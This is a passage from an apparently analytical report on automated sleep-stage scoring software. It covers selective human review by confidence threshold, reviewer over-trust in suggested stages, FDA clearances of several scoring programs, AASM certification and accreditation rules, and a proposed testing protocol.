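| SleepTransformer, least confident 50% | 50% | over 90% | under 3% |
| YASA, confidence below 80%, 75 nights | 30% (inferred) | 71% | 6% |
| YASA, confidence below 80%, 585 nights | 26% (inferred) | 76% | 4% |
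| Liang and colleagues, normal rule | 27% | 54% | 11% |
| Liang and colleagues, looser rule | 18% | 38% | 14% |

In these tests, marking epochs for review by their distance from a stage change worked less well than marking them by the program's own probabilities, probably because many errors lie far from any change.

### Errors that a threshold misses

Smoothing can give a doubtful epoch a high confidence score. In the earlier example of a hidden Markov model that deleted a one-epoch awakening, the neighbours favoured N2 by 81 to 1 and the epoch's own signal favoured W by 19 to 1. The combined odds are 81 to 19 for N2, a confidence of 0.81. If reviewers check only epochs with confidence below 0.8, they would miss the deleted awakening. A less distinct awakening is even harder to catch, because if its own signal favours W by only 5 to 1, the model's confidence in N2 rises to 0.94.

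Rules based on distance to a stage change miss the same epochs. Liang and colleagues measure that distance in the program's own hypnogram, where an awakening that the program has deleted leaves no stage change to measure from. Developers could instead flag every epoch where smoothing altered the stage the program had assigned from that epoch alone. This rule would catch the awakening in the example, but it would also flag the many isolated errors that smoothing correctly removes.

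A program can also lose its calibration on patients unlike those in its training data. Suppose that patients' weak spindles or slow brain waves when awake make it wrong on 25% of the epochs it scores with a confidence of 0.9. A reviewer who checks only epochs below 0.8 would miss all of those errors. Checking a fixed share of epochs avoids part of this problem, since it relies only on the order of the confidences. But then the reviewer checks 192 epochs from each night, whether the program has made 60 errors or 300.

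The choice of threshold can be quite informal. In *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight*, Holm, Jouan and colleagues (2024) describe a system that leaves gaps in the hypnogram where the aSAGA program is uncertain. They first derived a threshold from how often scorers agreed, then lowered it to 0.73 on a technologist's advice because there were too many gaps. They did not test how the change affected accuracy, and they note that the best value depends heavily on the scoring program.

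Any one of the 41 errors left in the worked example can still shift sleep latency or REM latency. The obvious safeguard is for a person to check the first epoch of sleep and the first epoch of REM in every recording, whatever the software's confidence score.

*Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* supports this. It compared a commercial program, Neurobit PSG, with two sets of human scorers on 86 patients at a Singapore hospital. The intra-class correlation between the program's REM latency and the human scorers' average was 0.86 before review and 0.96 after the hospital's technologists reviewed the program's scoring. For sleep latency, it rose from 0.91 to 0.97. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of review, because the same team of technologists supplied half of the human average.

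A reviewer who checks only the first REM epoch that a program finds will catch it if it is false, but will miss any earlier REM period that the program scored as another stage, which is the typical error in narcolepsy. If narcolepsy is possible, the reviewer would have to look at all 30 epochs of the first 15 minutes after sleep onset.

### Checking an epoch does not always correct it

The worked example assumed that a reviewer corrects every error among the 192 epochs. Liang and colleagues' results show that this is optimistic. On the epochs the system had marked as unreliable, two experienced scorers' final stages matched a third expert's about 74.5% of the time when they used the system and 74% when they worked without it. The software alone matched the expert on about 63% of these epochs.

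If a reviewer does as well as that on the 192 epochs in the example, 49 will still differ from the reference. Adding the 41 errors that nobody checked gives 90 disagreements, compared with 118 before review. Review therefore removes about a quarter of the disagreements, although the reviewed epochs contained 65% of them. The remaining disagreements are mostly on epochs where two careful people disagree.

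Full review has the same limit. The Singapore hospital's technologists reviewed every epoch that Neurobit PSG had scored and changed 10,160 of them, or 11.6%, most often from N2 to N1, from W to N1 and from N2 to N3. The changes raised agreement with the team's own earlier scoring from 79.6% to 82.2% but lowered agreement with an independent scorer at a US company from 79.6% to 78.4%. On the epochs where the two human scorings agreed, the program's scoring matched both 89.4% of the time, and the reviewed scoring did so 89.8% of the time. Some of the researchers worked for Neurobit, which has an interest in showing that review is unnecessary, but the results are what one would expect if reviewers mostly apply their own team's scoring style.

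Younes had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 with another program, Michele Sleep Scoring. Technologists edited automatic scorings of 42 recordings that they had scored by hand months earlier. They made an average of 253 changes per recording, which took 54.5 minutes. A third of these edits were later reversed or did not affect the clinical summary. In 67% of the epochs that technologists switched between W and non-REM sleep, the EEG showed neither stable wakefulness nor stable sleep, so the choice of stage was arbitrary.

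Younes then wrote an algorithm that suggested which parts of a recording to edit, and tested it on 60 new recordings. Editing time dropped from 59 minutes to 6. The test compared 15 reported variables with manual scoring, and these are the average intra-class correlations:

| Version of the automatic scoring | Correlation with manual scoring |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.77 |
| Edited only where the algorithm suggested | 0.87 |
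| Fully edited | 0.89 |

This is the strongest result in favour of selective review, because it is based on the clinical numbers instead of the share of matching epochs. But it is an average over 15 variables, and one of them could still do badly, possibly wake after sleep onset. For that variable, Koupparis and colleagues found an intra-class correlation of 0.91 when scorers edited the automatic result fully and 0.05 when they edited it minimally (cited in Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022, *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times*). Minimal editing can therefore preserve almost all of the agreement achieved by full editing or almost none of it, depending on the program and how it chooses the epochs.

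### Time saved

The saving from having a technologist check an entire automatic draft is easy to confuse with the saving from checking only part of it. Some studies measured savings for all scoring, including breathing events, and others for staging only.

| Study | Task | Slower method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman | Stages | By hand, 33 min | Full review of a draft, 25 min |
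| *Benchmarking performance of an automatic polysomnography scoring system* | Stages and events | By hand, 71 min | Full review of a draft, 32 min |
| Liang and colleagues, scorer 1 | Stages | By hand, 23 min | Review guided by marks, 11 min |
| Liang and colleagues, scorer 2 | Stages | By hand, 18 min | Review guided by marks, 7 min |
| Younes | Whole recording | Full review of a draft, 59 min | Suggested edits only, 6 min |
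| Holm and colleagues, technologist 1 | Stages and arousals | Full review of a draft, 30 min | Doubtful epochs only, 21 min |
| Holm and colleagues, technologist 2 | Stages and arousals | Full review of a draft, 37 min | Doubtful epochs only, 26 min |
| Holm and colleagues, technologist 3 | Stages and arousals | Full review of a draft, 111 min | Doubtful epochs only, 46 min |

An automatic draft saves only a modest amount of time in staging when a person still checks every epoch. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman had 12 technicians at one Dutch sleep centre score five recordings by hand and then, at least four months later, correct automatic scorings of the same recordings. The median time was eight minutes shorter when they corrected the automatic scorings.

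Liang and colleagues' scorers were faster, but they do not seem to have skipped the unmarked epochs. They spent about half a second on each unmarked epoch and a second on each marked one, which comes to roughly ten minutes for a 960-epoch night, close to the 11 minutes that scorer 1 needed. The two scorers' results on unmarked epochs also differed from each other, which could not have happened if both had left the software's stages unchanged. The study therefore tested a quick look at every epoch with extra attention to the doubtful ones. That may be a sensible way to work, but the study doesn't show what happens when nobody reviews the unmarked epochs.

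The 2024 trial by Holm and colleagues comes closer to a direct test because its technologists checked every epoch in some recordings and only the program's doubtful epochs in others. It was very small, with three technologists and ten home recordings. The researchers partly compared one person's time with another's, whereas the table compares each person's own times, though on different recordings. Agreement with an existing panel of ten scorers did not clearly fall. Kappa went from 0.87 to 0.86 for the first technologist, from 0.72 to 0.85 for the second, and from 0.84 to 0.80 for the third, who had the least experience and saved the most time. With five recordings in each condition, differences of this size could come from the recordings themselves.

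Penzel and Salanitro (2025), in *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring*, suggest that technicians could use the time saved to look for artefacts, guide patients and check quality. Finding artefacts would also help with selective review, because a loose electrode can cause a program to score an epoch wrongly with high confidence.

### Over-trust

A reviewer who sees the software's stage first may simply accept it. Studies of editing often report that scorers agree more with each other when they start from an automatic draft, and treat this as better quality. In the Dutch study, kappa between technicians rose from 0.76 to 0.80. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman also describe an earlier study by Anderer and colleagues in which it rose from 0.76 to 0.99 and the two experts changed an average of only 4% of epochs. Two people who each change 4% of the same draft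 will agree on at least 92% of epochs, whether or not the draft is right, and two who accept everything will have a kappa of 1. Higher agreement between editors is no evidence that they found the program's errors.

The nearest thing to a direct test is *World of ScoreCraft*, a small experiment by Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025). Sixteen technologists scored the same hour of sleep, recorded both with standard equipment and with a set that patients apply themselves. In some sessions, half of the epochs came with a suggested stage. Each suggestion was labeled as coming from a human or an AI, but one human scorer had supplied them all, and the researchers had changed a fifth of them to be wrong. The reference was the stage that the majority of the technologists chose when they scored the standard recording without suggestions.

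| Recording | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | 85.4% | 90.8% | 82.1% |
| Self-applied equipment | 81.5% | 88.0% | 74.2% |

The technologists rejected most of the wrong suggestions, but accepting the rest made their scoring less accurate. The loss was larger on recordings from the self-applied equipment, which most of them had never scored before. People seem to rely on suggestions more when they are less sure of themselves. Whether a suggestion was labeled as coming from a human or an AI made no significant difference.

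The experiment probably overstates both the harm from wrong suggestions and the benefit from correct ones, because comparing with the average over all epochs doesn't separate a suggestion's influence from the epoch's difficulty. Only some of the wrong suggestions were deliberate. The rest came from epochs where the scorer who supplied them disagreed with the majority, and such epochs are hard for everyone. Even without suggestions, the technologists would have done worse than average on those epochs and better than average on the ones that came with correct suggestions.

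The figures still matter for selective review, because reviewers check the epochs where the software is most often wrong. If the effects of suggestions in the table applied to SleepTransformer's output, showing its stages for a whole night, with 88% correct, would raise a technologist's accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points. On the least confident fifth of epochs, with 60% correct, the gain would be 2 points for standard recordings and 1 for self-applied ones. A clinic could hide the software's stages on those epochs and lose little accuracy, and the reviewer would then judge them independently.

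Beyond this experiment, there is little evidence on over-trust in sleep scoring. Holm and colleagues point out that most research measures the algorithms' accuracy and leaves out their effect on users. Their experiment covered one clean hour with no real software output, and the technologists spent about two seconds per epoch. None of the editing studies above planted known errors from a real program in full nights to see how many a reviewer would miss, and none followed technologists over months of use, when a program that is usually right might make them less careful. In the 2024 trial, two of the three technologists said in interviews that the program's suggestions might have biased their choices.

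## What regulators, certifiers and accreditors check today

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a sleep-scoring program. The AASM offers a voluntary certificate for such programs and accredits sleep laboratories, which must have a qualified person verify any scoring done by software. None of the published criteria counts errors at stage transitions. A few FDA files include errors per patient, but the targets were very wide.

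### Clearance by comparison

Companies bring sleep-scoring programs to the American market through 510(k) clearance. The company names a predicate, a similar device already on sale, and submits evidence that its own device is substantially equivalent in purpose, technology and performance. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for marketing, as it did for Somnum v3.0, a Korean program (FDA, 2026).

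A new program therefore has to do about as well as its predicate, an older program, whatever accuracy that program had. Once cleared, it can serve as the predicate for a later program. Somnum v3.0's predicate was an earlier version of Somnum, and that version's predicate was EnsoSleep, an American program cleared in 2017. EnsoSleep's benchmarks were two older programs, Sleep Profiler and Michele Sleep Scoring.

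The FDA publishes a manufacturer-written summary of each file. These summaries are the main public evidence of how companies tested their programs.

### SleepStageML

Beacon Biosignals applied to the FDA in October 2023 to sell SleepStageML, and the FDA cleared it on 8 March 2024 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2024). The program is a neural network that reads only the EEG, not the eye and chin signals. It is for overnight recordings of people aged 18 or over, made in a clinic with staff present. The clinic uploads a recording and gets the same file back with a stage added to every epoch. According to the indications for use, all outputs are "subject to review by a qualified clinician".

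Beacon's summary, published by the FDA, describes a test of SleepStageML on 100 existing clinical recordings from three sources. The patients were 19 to 83 years old, with 25 each having no, mild, moderate and severe sleep apnoea. Three registered technologists with at least five years' experience scored every recording independently. The reference for each epoch was the stage that at least two of them chose. SleepStageML matched the reference on 84.0% of epochs, which works out at a kappa of about 0.77.

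The comparison with the predicate, Sleep Profiler, used positive agreement, which is the share of epochs assigned to a stage in the reference scoring that the program assigned to the same stage. Sleep Profiler's figures came from a separate test on 43 people. The last column below is calculated from other figures in the summary.

| Stage | Reference epochs | Positive agreement, SleepStageML | Positive agreement, Sleep Profiler | SleepStageML's labels that match the reference |
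|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 21,668 | 88.9% | 73% | 95% |
| N1 | 3,877 | 58.4% | 25% | 42% |
| N2 | 42,587 | 79.8% | 77% | 93% |
| N3 | 6,210 | 93.0% | 76% | 50% |
| REM | 12,641 | 93.1% | 74% | 89% |

SleepStageML beat its predicate on every stage by this measure. It also compares well with people on W, N3 and REM, where the average scorer in the Sleep Revolution study matched the majority on 86.3%, 88.8% and 91.7% of epochs. On N1 and N2, it was about 6 or 7 points below the average scorer. The human scorers had an advantage because their own votes counted towards the majority.

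A comparison with a predicate can miss errors like those in the N3 row. SleepStageML found 93% of the N3 epochs, but it also labelled 7.1% of the 80,773 other epochs N3. That is about 5,700 false N3 epochs, almost as many as the 5,800 correct ones. In the average recording, the technologists' majority found 31 minutes of N3 and the program found 58. Nearly all of the excess probably came from N2. The harm is limited because no diagnosis depends on a cut-off in minutes of N3, but a doctor using the program's scoring would see much more deep sleep than the technologists found.

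Beacon also reported overall agreement for each stage, which counts an epoch as correct if the program and the reference agree on whether it belongs to that stage. This measure is very lenient for rare stages. SleepStageML's overall agreement for N1 was 94.5%. A program that never scored an epoch as N1 would have reached 95.5%, because only 3,877 of the 86,983 epochs were N1.

SleepStageML scored lower than the predicate, Sleep Profiler, on only one of the 15 figures in the comparison. It kept 92.9% of non-N3 epochs out of N3, against 94% for Sleep Profiler. Beacon concluded that SleepStageML was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, but its summary does not state the margin.

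The test left out 2,289 epochs on which all three technologists disagreed. These are the most ambiguous epochs in the recordings, so leaving them out makes the program look slightly better. If SleepStageML had been wrong on all of them, its agreement would have fallen from 84.0% to 81.9%. The exclusion matters more for stage boundaries and for N1, where such epochs are most common.

### Errors per patient and at transitions

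Beacon pooled the epochs of all 100 patients before calculating agreement. A pooled figure of 84% could mean that every recording was about 84% correct, or that 90 recordings were 87% correct and the other ten only 57%. A clinic would want to know which, because in the second case the program would produce a poor hypnogram for one patient in ten.

Beacon's confidence intervals suggest that the program detects W much better in some patients than in others. If every epoch were an independent observation, the interval for W would extend about 0.4 points on each side of 88.9%. Beacon's interval runs from 86.5% to 91.2%, about six times as wide. Beacon probably resampled whole patients, in which case the width implies a standard deviation between patients of roughly 12 points. The program would then miss about a quarter of W epochs in some patients and hardly any in others.

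The clearance summary for Beacon's SleepStageML gives no figures for sleep latency, REM latency, total sleep time or accuracy near stage changes. The intended patients include people with narcolepsy, but sleep apnoea was the only disorder Beacon considered when balancing the test group. The test recordings also had to last at least four hours, which excluded nap tests. A clinic therefore can't use the clearance as evidence that SleepStageML would detect early REM sleep.

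According to the device description, the returned file contains sleep stages, although the network calculates a probability for each stage. A clinic that wanted to review only the doubtful epochs would need those probabilities or some other rule for choosing which epochs to review.

### Updates without a new application

SleepStageML's clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, an agreement that lets a company make specified changes to a program without applying again. Sleep Review's *FDA Clears Beacon Biosignals Autoscoring Software* describes SleepStageML as the first sleep device cleared with such a plan. The clearance letter, which the regulatory firm Innolitics reproduces, requires a new application only if Beacon departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use.

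The plan allows four kinds of change:

- retraining the network, including with new data or, within limits, a new design;
- changing how the program filters the EEG first;
- changing how it turns probabilities into stages;
- changing the check that decides whether a recording is good enough to score.

Beacon has to repeat its tests after any of these changes. For each stage, the new version must be non-inferior to both the original program and Sleep Profiler. This applies to full nights, two-hour segments and recordings with the minimum set of EEG channels. Its agreement across all five stages must also be non-inferior to that of the best version released so far. Beacon must then tell its users about the new version and how well it performed.

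These safeguards are sensible, and the last one stops a program from getting slightly worse with every update, but they would not reliably catch a change that affected only brief stages. Suppose Beacon changed the step that converts probabilities to stages so that it smoothed the hypnogram more, and the new version deleted five real one-epoch awakenings per night. Over the 100 test recordings, that is 500 W epochs. Positive agreement for W would fall from 88.9% to 86.6%, which is still inside the original confidence interval, and agreement across all stages would fall by only 0.6 points. If the smoothing also removed 600 false stage changes elsewhere, overall agreement would rise, even though the new version could be worse for patients with broken sleep.

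### NEAT and Somnum v3.0

NEAT, a program from the Brain Electrophysiology Laboratory Company in Oregon, stages sleep from a single forehead EEG signal. Its summary, published by the FDA and dated April 2025, reports that the company ran NEAT and its predicate device, EnsoSleep, on the same two sets of recordings. NEAT was better at W, N1 and N3, and EnsoSleep was better at N2 and REM. The company concluded that the differences were largely within the range found among expert scorers.

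In that comparison, the share of N3 epochs that the predicate, EnsoSleep, found depended heavily on the set of recordings, which its competitor said "may raise concerns about generalizability". The competitor had an interest in finding weaknesses in EnsoSleep and may have tested a different version from the one now on sale. Even so, it relied on a program it considered unreliable on N3 to show that its own program was good enough.

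NEAT's summary does not give the number of patients or any results for individual patients. NEAT's indications also do not mention clinician review, whereas the indications for EnsoSleep state that a qualified clinician must verify all automatically scored events. NEAT is a prescription device, so a clinician still has to order its use.

The Somnum v3.0 file, from June 2026, is the most detailed of the three. Honeynaps, the manufacturer, tested the program on 100 overnight recordings from four American sleep centres, again using the majority score of three technologists as the reference. The program uses EEG, eye, chin and heart signals. It matched the reference on 93.6% of W epochs, 81.4% of N1, 93.7% of N2, 87.9% of N3 and 89.8% of REM.

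The comparison figure for N1 was 26.1%. Honeynaps had used the same figure for the earlier version, and its summary in FDA (2023) cites a 2017 study of forehead EEG as the source. The program easily exceeded that figure, but results from forehead electrodes are a weak benchmark for software that reads a full PSG.

Honeynaps also warned, unusually, that its results may be too optimistic for ambiguous epochs, because its agreement figures exclude the 1,938 of 92,383 epochs on which all three technologists chose different stages. A sleep physician settled these disputes, more than half of which concerned N1. This is the closest any of the three files comes to discussing errors at transitions, where ambiguous epochs are common.

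Somnum's files do contain errors per patient. For 13 values in the sleep report, Honeynaps compared the program's result for each patient with the technologists' and reported lower and upper limits of the difference. These are four of them, in minutes:

| Value | Target | Earlier Somnum, 48 patients | Somnum v3.0, 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | −120 to 60 | −20 to 10 | −6 to 18 |
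| Sleep latency | −5 to 40 | −23 to 8 | −8 to 8 |
| REM latency | −130 to 170 | −70 to 120 | −5 to 6 |
| N3 | −10 to 140 | −40 to 30 | −5 to 4.5 |

The targets are so wide that they hardly constrain a program. A program could get a patient's REM latency wrong by two hours and still meet the target. The earlier version fell outside the targets for sleep latency and N3 in one direction. Honeynaps counted both measures as passes by comparing the largest error in either direction with the largest error allowed. For sleep latency, these were 23 minutes and 40 minutes.

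Most of the results for v3.0 are far better than the targets, although its lower limit for sleep latency, −8 minutes, is also outside the target of −5. The best model in Phan and colleagues' study of children had an average error in REM latency of about 25 minutes, while Somnum's limits are 5 and 6 minutes. Errors that small would leave few patients with a misleading REM latency. However, Honeynaps ran the test itself, and the summary does not report how many patients had narcolepsy, so an independent test would make the REM latency result much more convincing.

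Somnum also diagnosed sleep apnoea accurately. It misclassified one of the 100 patients at an apnoea-hypopnoea index cutoff of 5 or more, and two at a cutoff of 15 or more. This fits the earlier finding that staging errors seldom change the index much.

| | SleepStageML | NEAT | Somnum v3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals for staging | EEG | One forehead EEG signal | EEG, eye, chin, heart |
| Patients in the main test | 100 | Not stated | 100 |
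| Errors per patient | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy near transitions | No | No | No |

### The European Union

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale. The regulation sets no minimum accuracy for sleep staging, either overall or at transitions.

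The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in such devices. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. This is directly relevant to a technologist who edits an automatic draft. The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a one-year delay, so manufacturers may have until August 2028.

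### The AASM's certificate

The AASM considers FDA clearance insufficient for sleep clinics. Its *Autoscoring Certification Program* says that the 510(k) process focuses on "comparison rather than validation", and that companies tend to rely on their own data, sometimes with small samples and routine cases. Steve Van Hout, the academy's executive director, told Arnett of Sleep Review that companies' tests for the FDA had varied widely, with no clear definition of acceptable performance.

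The three files support much of this criticism. NEAT's file gives no sample size, Somnum's targets were lax, and each company ran its own test. The criticism about small samples is weaker, because Beacon and Honeynaps each used 100 overnight recordings, about as many as the AASM used in its pilot programme.

The AASM's certification pilot opened in 2023 and covered sleep staging only. A reference panel of nine technologists and two physicians scored over 100 recordings. Companies paid $7,500 to apply. Philips's Sleepware G3 with Somnolyzer v4.0.2.0 was the first program to earn a certificate, according to the AASM's *Autoscoring Certification* page.

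The full programme has been open since April 2026. It tests software on more than 140 recordings of adults from accredited sleep centres, using scoring by a panel of 14 registered technologists as the reference. A company can seek a certificate for sleep stages, arousals, breathing events or leg movements, or for all four. The software must have 510(k) clearance or an application under way, and be able to score a raw overnight recording. EnsoSleep v8.3 received the first full certificate, which runs from October 2026 to October 2029, and is the only software on the current list.

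The certificate has two advantages over a company's own test. First, developers cannot choose the recordings, and in the pilot they could not have trained on them, because AASM staff obtained them privately. Second, a large panel gives a steadier reference than three technologists. If each panel member scored every recording, the AASM now has data on which epochs experts disagree about and how far each of those epochs is from a stage change.

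The AASM does not publish the pass marks for certifying sleep-scoring software. Its web pages state that certified software performs at a level comparable to manual scoring, and they give an email address for requesting the certification standards. A clinic can't tell from the pages whether a program had to match the average technologist or the best one, or whether it had to do so for every stage. The pages also include no results for the certified program. They don't mention accuracy near transitions or errors per patient, though the standards may cover one or both.

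"Comparable to manual scoring" can also be an easy standard to meet. On N1, a program could match the average scorer in the Sleep Revolution study and still get a third of the epochs wrong.

A certificate applies to a numbered version of a program and lasts three years, a year longer than in the pilot. Scoring software can change several times in that period, especially under a change control plan like SleepStageML's. A fixed set of recordings also can't show whether the program stays accurate in a particular laboratory, which the AASM asks for in its 2025 position statement. Van Hout told Arnett that the minimum performance may need to rise as software improves.

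### What accredited laboratories must do

The AASM accredits 2,300 sleep centres, by its own count. Accreditation is voluntary, and other organisations offer it too. AASM's *Standards for Accreditation* (2026), updated in June, contain three rules that determine how an accredited laboratory can use scoring software for overnight recordings:

- Standard L-20: the laboratory must score each epoch of each PSG for sleep stage, arousals, breathing events and limb movements, according to the current AASM scoring manual.
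- Standard L-22: a qualified person must have "verified and edited" any computer-assisted scoring before anyone interprets the study. Registered or certified sleep technologists qualify, as do respiratory therapists with a sleep specialism and board-certified medical staff.
- Standard L-2: a person board-certified in sleep medicine must interpret the study or review the interpretation.

The standards define interpretation to include a review of the raw data, so the interpreter cannot work from the hypnogram alone. They make no exception for software with an AASM certificate. A laboratory that uses EnsoSleep v8.3 therefore has to verify the program's scoring as it would any other program's.

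The AASM enforces some of these rules more strictly than others. L-2 is a Category I standard, and failing to meet it is immediate cause for denying or revoking accreditation. L-20 and L-22 are Category II standards. If a laboratory fails to meet one, the AASM can still grant accreditation on condition that the laboratory fixes the problem by a deadline. A laboratory that skipped verification would therefore be in breach but would normally get a chance to correct this.

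American insurers pay for an overnight study under a billing code. The standard code for adults covers sleep staging with at least four other measurements and a technologist in attendance, but does not specify whether a person or a program assigns the stages. Insurers and Medicare's regional contractors can add their own conditions, so a laboratory would need to check its payers' policies as well as its accreditation requirements before reducing human review.

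### What "verified" leaves open

L-22 does not define verification. L-20 requires only that every epoch have a score, which a program can supply. Laboratories could read the two rules together in at least three ways.

On the strictest reading, a technologist does a full manual review, examining each epoch closely enough to score it and correcting the stage where necessary.

A looser reading would accept a quick review of the whole night, which seems to be how Liang and colleagues' scorers worked. The scorer sees every epoch, but half a second is hardly enough time to decide whether slow waves fill 5 seconds of it or 6.

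The requirement that "computer-assisted scoring of PSG must be verified" most naturally refers to all of the scoring. The wording doesn't clearly rule out selective review, in which the technologist verifies the scoring by checking only the doubtful epochs and the start of sleep and REM. But a laboratory that left 80% of epochs unseen would risk its accreditation. The laboratory could ask the AASM for a ruling first.

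The word "edited" is also unclear. If a technologist checks a night and agrees with every stage, the unedited recording looks the same as one that nobody checked. L-22 sets no minimum review time and does not require the laboratory to record which epochs the reviewer looked at or changed. An inspector could confirm that a technologist signed off the study, but not how carefully they checked it.

Board-certified physicians are among those who can verify the software's scoring, and they can also interpret the study, so one person may be able to do both. This would fit the suggestion in the AASM's 2020 position statement that a centre could drop the technologist's review once it trusted a program. The physician would still have to verify and edit the scoring before interpreting the study.

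### Checking the people who score

Accredited laboratories also have to measure how well their scorers agree with a specialist. Under standard N-24, each scorer and a board-certified specialist independently score the same 200 consecutive epochs in each of three recordings every quarter, or 2,400 epochs (20 hours of sleep) a year. The laboratory calculates the percentage of epochs on which the two agree, and sets its own minimum for agreement. According to AASM's *Inter-scorer Reliability (ISR) Fact Sheet*, a laboratory can instead use the academy's online programme, which provides 200 epochs a month already scored by an expert panel.

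N-24 requires a laboratory to test any technologist who scores even one recording. The standards contain no equivalent requirement for software, even when a program drafts the scoring of every recording.

The measure also gives little information about accuracy at transitions. Suppose that about 45 of the 200 epochs are transition epochs and that a laboratory requires at least 85% agreement. A scorer could then disagree with the specialist on 30 epochs and still pass. If all 30 were transition epochs, the scorer would have got two thirds of the transition epochs wrong. A stretch of 200 epochs lasts 100 minutes, so it may not include the start of sleep or the first REM period, and the percentage cannot show whether the scorer would have reported the right latencies.

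The test also differs from daily work in laboratories that use autoscoring, because technologists score the test epochs independently but spend much of their working time correcting the program's draft. In the small experiment by Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues, technologists scored less accurately when the suggested stage was wrong. N-24 would not detect a technologist who agrees closely with the specialist in the quarterly test but overlooks the program's errors in daily work.

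## What evidence would justify dropping full manual review

No regulator has published a test that sleep-scoring software must pass before clinics may stop full manual review. The closest thing is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general. The guidance isn't binding, and in October 2026 the agency listed finishing it among its priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The protocol below adapts the draft to sleep staging. Any steps not credited to the FDA, and all the numerical limits, are proposals based on the evidence about errors at transitions.

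### Fix the use first

A program might be safe to use unreviewed in an apnoea study and unsafe in a narcolepsy work-up, because the seriousness of its errors depends on what the clinic uses the scoring for. An FDA discussion paper (2026) considers both how serious a device's wrong output would be and how independently the device acts, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The paper covers only generative AI, which sleep-scoring programs are not, but the same two factors are useful here, since dropping review makes a program more independent.

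| Use | Result that matters | What counts as a failure | Errors that matter little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apnoea study | Apnoea-hypopnoea index | The patient crosses 5, 15 or 30 events per hour | N2 scored as N3, boundaries off by an epoch or two |
| Narcolepsy work-up | Sleep latency, early REM sleep | The average latency crosses 8 minutes, or early REM sleep is missed or invented | Minutes of N2 and N3 |
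| Drug trial | Difference between group averages | The scoring creates or hides a drug effect | Random errors that are equally common in both groups |

Random scoring errors do the least harm in drug trials, because adding participants can compensate for them. Suppose total sleep time varies between participants with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and the program adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. The combined standard deviation is √(40² + 20²), or about 45 minutes, so the trial needs about 25% more participants to detect the same effect. A program that overestimates everyone's sleep by 10 minutes doesn't affect the comparison between groups. But if it overestimates by 10 minutes in the drug group and 2 in the placebo group, the drug will appear to add 8 minutes of sleep even if it has no effect. Drugs can change brain waves, which may change the program's errors,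 so testers have to check the program against human scorers in each group separately.

### Build the reference from several scorers

The FDA recommends that each person who labels test data work without knowing the others' decisions. It also wants companies to describe the uncertainty in their reference labels and how much the clinicians who produced them differ. For sleep staging, this means scorers should start from the raw signals, not an automatic draft. They should also come from different centres, because colleagues share scoring habits.

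When scorers and software are both compared with the majority score, a scorer whose own vote counts towards that majority has an advantage. Bakker and colleagues avoided this by comparing each scorer with the majority of the other scorers, and the program with those same majorities.

The testers should then sort the program's errors by whether the scorers agreed and by whether the epoch was next to a stage change in the majority's hypnogram. Here are two invented programs on the same 960-epoch night:

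| Epochs | Number | Errors, program A | Errors, program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers unanimous, stable | 500 | 5 | 40 |
| Scorers unanimous, transition | 60 | 3 | 15 |
| Scorers split, stable | 240 | 45 | 30 |
| Scorers split, transition | 160 | 62 | 30 |
| All | 960 | 115 | 115 |

Both programs score 88% of epochs correctly, but on epochs where the scorers were unanimous, program A makes only 8 errors and program B makes 55. A is therefore clearly the safer program to leave unreviewed. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, and accuracy on transition epochs alone would make B look better.

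Larger panels agree unanimously on fewer epochs, partly because of careless slips. Testers should therefore fix the panel size in advance and also report errors on epochs where all but one scorer agreed.

Tests of a program should also count the recordings it rejects. The FDA warns in its draft that a quality check may discard difficult cases along with bad ones, and recommends recalculating the results as if the program had failed on every discarded case. If a program rejects 10 of 140 nights and gives the right clinical result on 126 of the other 130, its success rate is 97% on the nights it scored, but 90% if the rejected nights count as failures. The same rule should apply to epochs without a majority stage, which companies have left out of their tests for the FDA.

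### Measure the timing of each boundary

Counting wrong epochs near a transition doesn't show whether the program found the transition late or missed it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking PPG-based Sleep Staging*, proposed two measures that separate these errors. They designed the measures for photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical pulse signal that a fingertip sensor or smartwatch records, and combined N1 and N2 into one light-sleep stage.

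A predicted stage change counts as a match if it is of the same type as a real one, for example from light sleep to REM, and falls within 10 seconds of it. Boundary error is the average time between matched changes. Transition F1 is calculated like the F1 score for a stage, but from stage changes instead of epochs, so missed and false changes both lower it. Their best network had a boundary error of 4.6 seconds and a transition F1 of 59%.

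Boundary error can mislead by itself because it excludes every change the program missed and can't exceed the matching limit. The limit can affect which program looks better. With a 5-second limit, the network PPG-TCN had a smaller error than another network, CWT-ResNet (3.8 against 4.1 seconds), but with a 10-second limit its error was larger (6.8 against 6.1). The reference times are also uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues used an algorithm to estimate them from 30-second labels. The algorithm's boundaries differed from an expert panel's by an average of 4.2 seconds, nearly as much as the best network's error.

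An overnight EEG test could use the same measures on ordinary 30-second scoring, with a wider limit of four epochs, or two minutes. Take an invented stretch of sleep that includes a one-epoch awakening:

| Stage change | Panel, first epoch of new stage | Program | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| W to N1 | 20 | 21 | 30 s late |
| N1 to N2 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| N2 to W | 200 | missed | none |
| W to N2 | 201 | missed | none |
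| N2 to REM | 230 | 233 | 90 s late |

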